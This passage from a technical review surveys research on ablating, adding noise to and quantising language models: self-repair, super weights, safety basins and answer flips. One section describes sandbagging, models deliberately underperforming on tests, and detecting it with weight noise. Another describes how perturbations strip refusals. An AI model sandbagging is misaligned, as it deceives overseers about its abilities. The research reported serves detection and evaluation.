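The first layer was again the exception, because without it the models spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is part of the initial look-up of token vectors, and that without it later layers receive input they cannot use. In Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations there matters little.

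GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers used dropout in training, which probably encourages redundancy, or because its layers are smaller, so each deletion removes fewer weights. These models are old and small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer ones.

### What replaces the missing component

Skipping a layer is the same as setting its output to zero. But later layers were trained with the values that the skipped layer normally produces, and zero may not be one of them, so researchers use several replacements for the output.

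| Method | Replacement for the component's output | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Later layers treat zero as an absence of information |
| Mean ablation | The average over many inputs | The average is a value that later layers can handle |
| Resample ablation | The value from another, randomly chosen input | A normal value does little harm in the wrong context |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | The best possible result without the component is the right comparison |

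A component might output +5 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −5 when it is plural. If both are equally common, the mean is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both supply a value that the component never produces. Resampling supplies a normal value, but half the time it is the wrong one and gives later layers false information about the sentence. If a component's output instead always lies between 9 and 11, the mean is a sensible replacement, while zero is far outside the range.

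Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the addition of misleading information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it into a state that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know how important a component is needs to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Optimal ablation therefore uses the constant

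$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output for input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its output when the component's value is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Among replacements that carry no information about the input, none can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture cannot beat its best member.

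Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Each sentence stops before the recipient's name, which the model has to supply. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing.

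The choice of method also affected which components seemed most important. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a standard of comparison, which takes the replacement value from a nearly identical sentence with different names, so most of the context still fits. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation. These results come from a single task on a small model. Optimal ablation also takes extra work, because a researcher has to search for the best constant for each component and task.

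Other conclusions hold when the method changes. Roll and colleagues found broadly similar symptoms whether they set weights to zero or to their average. The least harmful replacement is also not always the relevant one. If a memory fault sets a value to zero, an engineer needs to know the full effect, including the resulting spoofing.

### Self-repair

Later components can partly make up for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer directly adds to the logit of the top token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is removed and later layers recompute their outputs.

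McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less harm than losing its direct effect alone would, even though removal can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with values from other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

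Some late MLP layers also compensated by lowering the leading token's score less than usual when an attention layer that supported that token was missing. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, which an earlier theory had proposed as their cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on general text. They define

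$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, in models from several families. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much from token to token that an average describes individual cases poorly. For some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, and the correct token's logit went up.

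Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

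If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so self-repair is 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough.

This kind of repair does not preserve the model's choice of token, because rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the runner-up in the example has a logit of 14.8 and received nothing from the head. Without the head, the two logits are 14.5 and 14.8 before rescaling, and 14.79 and 15.10 after it. Rescaling restores more than half of the lost logit, but the runner-up is still ahead, so the top token changes.

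Rushing and Nanda call a second mechanism anti-erasure. If a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. The 0.7 counts as self-repair, although no component has taken over the head's function. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different prompts involved different neurons. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most active for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

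It is not clear why models behave this way. One proposal, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If one head fails to do a task, the stream still contains the information that the task is needed, and a later head can do it instead. Rushing and Nanda cite evidence on both sides, including their impression that some basic kinds of attention head are not repaired at all. They also warn that some self-repair may just be a side effect of putting a model into an unnatural state.

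More recent work shows that layers counteract each other even when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. This pattern did not appear until later in training.

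Patrawala and colleagues then varied the strength of one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B. When they doubled the output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing output, most clearly in the early layers. This resembles self-repair, although they caution that it may have a different cause. GPT-2 did not show the normal pattern of correction, yet it tolerated layer deletion better than Pythia in the earlier experiments, so the pattern cannot be necessary for robustness.

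### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Not every part of a model is redundant. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. Size alone does not explain the importance of these weights. According to Apple, whose researchers took part in the work, removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, makes a model only slightly worse.

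A super weight produces an enormous activation that later layers carry forward almost unchanged, whatever the prompt. According to Apple, without this activation, stopwords (very common words such as "the") become much more likely and words that carry meaning become less likely. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) links such activations to attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. The weight seems to act more like a setting that the whole model depends on than a store of any particular fact.

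Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models, and it severely damaged all of them. The figures below show the models' accuracy on four-option science questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
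| OLMo-7B | 2 | 73.3% | 60.5% |

The accuracy of OLMo-7B understates the damage, as its enormous rise in perplexity showed.

Newer designs may be less fragile. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found no super weights in three such models but found them in a fourth, Qwen3-MoE. With its super weights removed, Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on 570 multiple-choice questions. When sampled at a temperature of 2, it wrote strings of asterisks and repeated words, while at ordinary settings it often ended its reply at once. Wesel's explanation is that most mixture-of-experts training spreads the work more evenly across experts, but testing this would require expensive training runs.

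Larger parts can be critical in these models too. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts greatly reduces output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning.

Two models of similar size can respond very differently to similar damage. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes removing the most active channel, a single position in the activation vector, from each of two models. LLaDA-8B, which fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, fell into repetition loops on every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems. One channel in LLaDA was far larger than the rest, while the largest channels in Llama were similar in size.

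Training conditions affect whether such extreme activations develop. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion weights that never developed the usual extreme activations because its makers chose a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. It is reasonable to expect fewer critical weights in that model, but the absence of these activations does not prove it.

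Parts that look minor can also be critical. A weight matrix can be broken down into components of different strengths. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that removing 7,013 weaker components from one type of attention matrix in LLaMA-3-8B lowered the model's accuracy on a broad set of exam questions from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is about chance. Removing the largest individual entries from the same type of matrix lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

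### Lesions that affect some abilities more than others

An ablation that leaves a model fluent but changes one kind of behaviour is especially relevant to drift. In a mild example from the same study of LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy fell noticeably less in the social sciences than in the humanities, science and mathematics when the damage fell short of collapse. In the two cases of total collapse, accuracy fell about equally in all subjects.

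Studies based on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, look for more specific patterns. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports that removing selected experts from a mixture-of-experts model can reproduce both patterns.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares targeted with random damage. The researchers lesioned 2% of a model's units and asked it, "How are you today?" After random damage, the open model OLMo replied that it was fine and asked the question back. After damage to units associated with Wernicke's aphasia, it replied, "You are not an AI model," which is grammatical but unrelated to the question. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates that the effect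 of damage depends on more than the amount.

Roll and colleagues tested the comparison with human patients more strictly. They scored 112,426 responses from five lesioned models and 6,000 samples of human speech on the same list of symptoms. Some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, but overall the models differed from the patients in which symptoms occurred together and how often each appeared. A model can therefore match a broad category such as "Broca's" and still differ greatly from the patients.

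The lesions did have consistent effects. Damage to MLPs produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and damage to attention did so in 56.8%, but the symptoms differed. MLP damage more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word form. Lesions in early layers tended to disturb grammar and meaning, and those in later-middle layers tended to disturb fluency and word form. Models trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, though the relative frequencies of the symptoms were similar. Another language model scored the responses, and some details of the symptoms depended on which model did the scoring.

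### What an ablation result can establish

A component may matter even if removing it has no visible effect, because a later component may have taken over its role (self-repair). McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to have such backups.

Testing components one at a time can also be misleading, because a layer that seems dispensable in an intact model may be essential once others are damaged. Roll and colleagues saw no symptoms when they damaged single layers of the larger model, but it did much worse when they damaged several at once. When they removed a quarter of the weights from one type of MLP matrix, 41% of responses fell into repetition loops. Similar damage to one type of attention matrix left the rate at 2%, close to normal.

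The test may also be too coarse. A multiple-choice exam can miss severe damage to a model's ability to write, as it did with Qwen3-MoE. On easy questions, the model prefers one answer by such a wide margin that small shifts do not change its choice. A null result shows only that removing the component, with the replacement used, did not change the tested outputs enough for the test to detect.

Inferring an important role from a large effect also has problems. Much of the effect may be spoofing, and even a genuine effect does not show what a component does. For example, removing a super weight destroys a model's ability to answer science questions, but this does not show that the weight stores scientific knowledge.

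A training experiment by Subramanian and colleagues supports this distinction. They froze all of OLMo-1B except 4,096 of its largest weights, which they treated as super weights, and trained those on science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to chance. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, accuracy rose to 64.2%. Training the weights that stand out in a model therefore does not necessarily help it learn a task.

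Even the direction of an ablation's effect can be misleading. Rushing and Nanda removed a head from the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only layer normalisation could respond to its removal. With zero ablation, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been supporting that token. A researcher who looked only at that logit would have concluded that the head was lowering it.

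## Experiments that add noise

Noise injection can show how much disturbance a network tolerates before its answers change, because the researcher chooses the size of the random shifts.

The shifts usually follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of them are smaller than σ. With weight noise, a researcher draws the shifts once and adds them to a copy of the model, so they stay the same for every question. With activation noise, the researcher adds the shifts while the model processes a text, and they can differ from token to token or affect only one layer. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that some models can recognise activation noise.

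Networks tolerate some noise because independent errors partly cancel. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If it has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and every weight is off by a random amount of typical size σ, the error in the sum is typically σ times the square root of 4,096, or 64σ. If all the errors pushed the sum in the same direction, the error would be 4,096σ.

### Setting the size of the noise

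The simplest choice is an absolute σ, where the noise has the same standard deviation for every weight. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added such noise to chat models such as Qwen2.5-7B. At σ = 0.003, each weight barely moves, but the total distance moved across 7 billion weights is about 251 (0.003 times the square root of 7 billion). However, the same σ does more harm to a matrix of small weights than to a matrix of large ones.

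Relative noise avoids this by scaling the shifts to each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) or to each layer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew a random direction $d_i$ for each layer $i$ and changed the layer's weights $\theta_i$ to

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\|\theta_i\|\,\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. With α = 0.1, every layer moves by 10% of its own length. Noise levels from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the scaling is the same.

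Errors in some hardware can be modelled with noise that multiplies each weight. *BayesFT* (Ye, Mei and colleagues, 2022) studied analog memory chips, which store weights as electrical resistances that vary with heat and manufacturing differences. It modelled this variation as $\theta' = \theta e^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.6, about two thirds of the weights are between 0.55 and 1.82 times their original value. A weight of zero stays at zero, and no weight changes sign. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, accuracy began to fall noticeably at about σ = 0.2 after ordinary training, but did not fall up to σ = 0.6 when dropout rates were chosen for robustness.

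For activations, researchers often rotate the vector instead of simply adding noise, so that its length stays the same:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,d$$

Here $d$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the activation $a$. A 30° rotation keeps 87% of the original vector and adds a new component half as long as the original.

### Dose curves

A dose curve gives a model's score at a series of noise levels, such as those in the TinyChange benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured the following curve for Qwen2.5-7B on short programming tasks.

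| Noise level (thousandths) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

The full curve shows a slow decline followed by a collapse between noise levels 4 and 5.5. Testing at a single level would miss this pattern, because the model would appear immune to noise at level 1 and destroyed by it at level 6.

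The outputs may have changed even where the score is flat. Chen and colleagues found that lightly perturbed copies of a model often worded their answers differently, even under greedy decoding, but still reached the right result.

An average over several noisy copies can also hide a sudden collapse. If ten copies each drop abruptly from a full score to zero, but at different noise levels, their average declines gradually even though no single copy does. Reporting the individual curves as well helps reveal these collapses.

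### How seeds and test formats affect the result

In 2026, Badkur and Dak added noise to each tensor of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to test how much the choice of seed matters. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so each seed produces a different noisy copy of the model. Their noise level σ is presumably relative to the tensor, since an absolute σ of 0.2 would be more than thirty times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B stopped solving any programming tasks.

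At σ = 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its original score on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey instructions such as a length limit, but only 45.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The difference was statistically significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.033). It may arise because a calculation has many steps, any of which can go wrong. If a correct solution depends on 100 tokens and each has a 99.2% chance of staying correct under the noise, the whole solution has only about a 45% chance of staying correct.

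Refusals of harmful requests varied far more from seed to seed than capabilities did. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 67.6% for refusals and under 13% for the capabilities. If the mean refusal rate were 50%, the standard deviation would be about 34 percentage points, so one noisy copy might refuse most harmful requests while another complied with most. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would take about 46 seeds for refusals, but only two for a capability with a coefficient of 13%.

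Badkur and Dak also perturbed one component at a time. Which components mattered seemed to depend on the ability being tested, but the tests also used different formats, which could have explained the differences. To separate the two explanations, they gave the model the same multiple-choice exam in both formats, with very strong noise (σ = 2.0) on the attention component of one late layer. When software compared the log probabilities of the ready-made answers, the model kept 47.4% of its score. When the model had to write its answer, the score fell to 4.4%, and in 93.1% of cases the software could not find an answer in the text.

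Even the 47.4% may overstate how much ability the model kept, because guessing among the exam's four options would score 25%. If the intact model scored 66%, as the similar LLaMA-3-8B did in an ablation study, the altered model scored about 31%, and guessing would count as keeping 38%. Badkur and Dak conclude that scoring by log probability cannot establish that a model with altered weights still generates usable answers.

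### Stable regions in activation space

Dose curves for activations often have a flat stretch too. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied it by blending activations from two prompts. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The most likely next token is "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. The researchers took the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, moved it in small steps from one prompt's value to the other's, and ran the remaining layers on each blend.

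The final activations barely changed at first, jumped at about the halfway point, and barely changed after that. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For very similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly linear, which suggests that both prompts lay in the same region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after longer training, and untrained models showed almost no jump. The results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

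Later work did find flat stretches in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and five other models and measured the effect near the end of the network. They wanted to know whether the flat stretch ends sooner in directions that carry meaning. They found such directions by averaging the difference between activations for matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

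Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which two directions, used separately, produce a set amount of change. For a mixture of the two, with proportions set by $\varphi$, the angle $\alpha$ that produces the same change roughly follows

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p$ is 2, two equally sensitive directions can be mixed without any loss of effect. Random directions gave values of $p$ close to 2, while the meaningful ones gave about 2.3. The difference is consistent across models but small. At $p$ = 2.3, the sine of the angle has to be only about 5% larger for an equal mixture to have the same effect as either direction alone.

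Sensitivity to individual directions varied much more. The change in output, measured by KL divergence, was about 70 times as large for the most sensitive direction as for the least sensitive. The researchers had to give up their plan to use one threshold for all directions, because some never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that the flat stretches occur because layers push disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text. In models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from real text lay in separate basins, with zones between them where the layers pushed neighbouring points apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and variance as real ones generally shared one basin, but later layers moved them towards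 the regions that real activations occupy.

This could explain why a perturbed model can stay fluent while its answer changes. If a disturbance pushes an activation across a boundary between basins, later layers may correct it towards the wrong basin, much as the lesioned reading network of 1991 settled on a neighbouring word. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the activation at a single token position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. But that shift was deliberate, and random noise of the same size would seldom point towards the refusal basin.

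### The safety basin in weight space

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they added noise to the weights of four open chat models. They gave each noisy copy 80 harmful requests and counted a response as unsafe if it contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. The refusal rate stayed close to the original under mild noise, then dropped abruptly as the noise increased. Peng and colleagues named the flat part before the drop the safety basin. Just outside it, the models still wrote fluent text, so their behaviour had drifted rather than broken down. Scores on three exam subjects, by contrast, declined gradually from the start.

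Searching for refusal phrases is a crude way to judge safety. In one test, a model without safety training repeated its system prompt, and the software counted that as a refusal.

Peng and colleagues also defined a score, VISAGE, that is roughly the average share of harmful requests that copies refuse across random directions and noise levels. The four original models each complied with at most 2.5% of harmful requests, but their VISAGE scores differed, so they were less alike than their ordinary test results indicated. Other researchers have since used the score to compare methods for restoring safety after fine-tuning, as in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025).

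Chen and colleagues dispute the contrast between safety and capability. They found basins for mathematics, programming and general knowledge as well when the model had to generate its answers. When they measured the probability of given text instead, the curve was smooth, and they attribute the gradual decline in the earlier study to such a measure. A written answer counts as either right or wrong, so small shifts in probability often leave the score unchanged. Together with Badkur and Dak's result, this means that neither format is always more sensitive. Measuring probabilities detects the effects of mild noise earlier, while scoring generated text reveals a collapse that multiple-choice scoring can miss.

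The width of the basin depends on the model. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear basin, while the 32B version had one nearly twice as wide as the 7B version. In Llama and Qwen, safety survived about as much noise as general knowledge did. In a Mistral model, safety failed at a much lower noise level, so at some levels the model kept its knowledge but lost its refusals, a change that an ordinary knowledge test would not detect.

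It is not clear how many random directions such studies need. Peng and colleagues tried eight on one model and found that the average of three was close enough. Chen and colleagues report that different directions gave nearly identical curves. Badkur and Dak found large variation in refusals, which seems to contradict both. The edge of the basin might explain this, because small differences between copies near a steep drop determine which ones still refuse. VISAGE would smooth out such differences because it averages over all noise levels. But the studies also used different models and kinds of scaling, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

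### Noise as a probe for hidden ability

Noise normally lowers a model's score, so a rise could mean that something had been holding the score down. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) applies this idea to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Tice and colleagues added increasing noise to the weights of sandbagging and ordinary models. The ordinary models got predictably worse, while the sandbagging ones sometimes improved. They explain that noise disrupts the mechanism behind the poor performance before it destroys the ability. With this method, they recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to.

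A later test was less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) first confirmed that its version of the method worked on models that had been told to underperform. It then tried the method on two models, Cedar and Oak, that had been trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. According to an online summary, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, noise sometimes raised these models' scores, but unreliably and much less than it had for the prompted models. The method also took a surprising amount of computing.

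The test used an improvement ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy over all noise levels and seeds}}{\text{mean accuracy without noise}}$$

Taking the highest of many results favours lucky ones. Suppose a model answers half of 100 questions correctly on average, and noise changes which ones it gets right without changing its ability. The standard deviation of its score is then about 5 points, and the best of 20 independent runs would score about 59, a ratio of nearly 1.2. The researchers therefore also measured the ratio for the same models with the password, when they were not meant to underperform.

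Noise can also produce real improvements in ordinary models. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that random changes to the weights of large models often make them better at a particular task. Sampling many noisy copies, keeping the best and combining their answers by voting was competitive with standard training methods. Small models rarely improved. A higher score under noise is therefore weaker evidence of sandbagging in a large model than it first appeared.

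Many of these gains disappear on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar search in 18 models, with 300 random changes at several noise levels. The researchers kept the 20 copies that scored best on one set of maths problems and tested them on another. In 12 of the models, at least one copy still beat the original, but on average only 20% of the selected copies did.

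The gains may not depend on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) kept the original weights in every copy and added a fixed set of random numbers to each copy's logits. Selecting the best copies and letting them vote still improved performance substantially. Useful structure may still exist near the original weights, but a score can rise without any disruption inside the model. An unexpected rise is a reason to investigate further, and it is more convincing if it recurs on new questions and does not appear in comparable ordinary models.

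### Faults that random noise misses

Adding random noise shows how a model responds to changes in most directions, but the model can be very sensitive in a few others. Chen and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at the noise level they tested. When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, every ability they measured collapsed at the smallest step. Random errors partly cancel, but this protects the model only if the errors are independent.

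Changing a model's weights in some directions harms one ability and spares another. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in the direction that training on insecure code would initially push them. The model lost its safety much sooner than it did along the corresponding direction for secure code, while its general knowledge was about equally stable along both. A test with random noise would not have predicted this difference.

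Errors from replacing an activation with an approximation are also structured. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a study in which such a replacement changed the output more than a random error of the same size. It also cites later work in which the difference was not unusually large when the random errors were more like real activations. How harmful a structured error looks therefore depends partly on the kind of noise it is compared with.

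Gaussian noise is also a poor model of a fault that makes a huge change to one number. Among 8 billion random shifts, the largest is typically only between six and seven standard deviations, but a faulty memory cell can make a weight many orders of magnitude too large. Mild noise doesn't imitate the loss of a super weight either, because it leaves that weight close to its original value. A model can therefore have a reassuring dose curve and still fail when it loses a single weight.

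## Experiments with compressed models

Most people who alter the inside of a trained network do it to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Nikolić and colleagues mention hundreds of published quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone. The makers of such versions want them to behave like the original, and the usual evidence that they do is a benchmark score that has hardly changed.

### How rounding and pruning change the weights

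Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. A grid with $b$ bits has $2^b$ levels. If the weights in a block run from $L$ to $U$, the spacing between levels is

$$\Delta = \frac{U-L}{2^b-1}$$

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) gives the example of a block whose weights run from −0.8 to 1.2. With 4 bits, the grid spacing is 2/15, or about 0.133. A weight of 0.50 is 1.30 above the bottom of the grid, which is 9.75 steps. The software rounds this to 10 and stores that integer. When the model runs, it converts the integer back to a weight of −0.8 + 10 × 2/15 ≈ 0.533.

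| Bits | Levels | Spacing | 0.50 becomes | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.502 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.286 | 0.629 | 0.057 |

The error is at most half the spacing, but within that limit it depends on where the weight falls. For example, the weight of 0.05 is closer to its true value with 3 bits than with 4. On average, errors grow with the spacing, which is 17 times as large at 4 bits as at 8.

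Some formats centre the grid on zero. In this example, the grid would then run from −1.2 to 1.2, and the levels below −0.8 would be unused. The spacing would be 1.2 times as large and the error variance 1.44 times as large.

Most formats use a separate grid for each small block of weights, so one large weight affects only its own block. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods, also run sample text through the model to reduce the effect of rounding error. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset earlier errors, and AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations.

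Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Removing half of the weights 0.50, −0.40, 0.05 and −0.03 this way zeroes 0.05 and −0.03. Pruning this way assumes that small weights contribute little, which can be wrong. The weight 0.05 contributes 1.0 if its activation is 20, while −0.40 contributes only −0.40 if its activation is 1. Wanda accounts for this by also using activations to choose which weights to remove.

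### What pruned image classifiers forget

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, asked which images compression affects most. They trained 30 image classifiers for each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. For every image in the ImageNet test set, they compared the pruned networks' most common answer with that of the unpruned networks.

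Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the most common answer changed for 5,136 images, or 10.3% of the test set. Accuracy changed significantly more or less in 637 of the 1,000 classes than it did overall, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

The evidence is much weaker for mild compression. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely alters them, yet the most common answer changed for 2,019 images, and 58 classes passed the test for an uneven effect. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would pass by chance. Pruning 30% of the weights gave similar figures, 1,819 images and 68 classes. Many of these changes probably occurred because separately trained networks disagree anyway. Two kinds of 8-bit quantisation affected 119 and 144 classes, more than expected by chance but far fewer than heavy pruning did.

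Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 of the images. Images on which the models' most common answer had changed were more likely than the others to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% compared with 9%), to show several objects (59% compared with 40%) and to require a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (44% compared with 9%). Many of the changed answers were therefore on images with no single obvious answer.

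### Answer flips in language models

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues introduced a measure for compressed language models called answer flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. They tested six quantisation methods, mainly on Llama 2 and Yi chat models, and tried pruning and layer removal on a smaller scale. The table below shows their results for two Llama 2 chat models on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question.

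| Method | 7B: accuracy change (points) | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy change (points) | 70B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 | 0.60% | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% | −0.55 | 3.32% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 | 7.50% | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 | 8.26% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
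| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65% | −0.78 | 5.65% |

Methods that use the same number of bits can cause very different numbers of flips. GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused almost none, while the other two 8-bit methods, which also round activations, caused many more. The number of flips also depends on the type of question. With the 8-bit bitsandbytes method, the accuracy of the base version of Llama2-70B on grade-school maths problems barely changed (54.6% before, 54.3% after), but 14.3% of its answers flipped. On trivia questions, which it answered more accurately, only 2.1% flipped.

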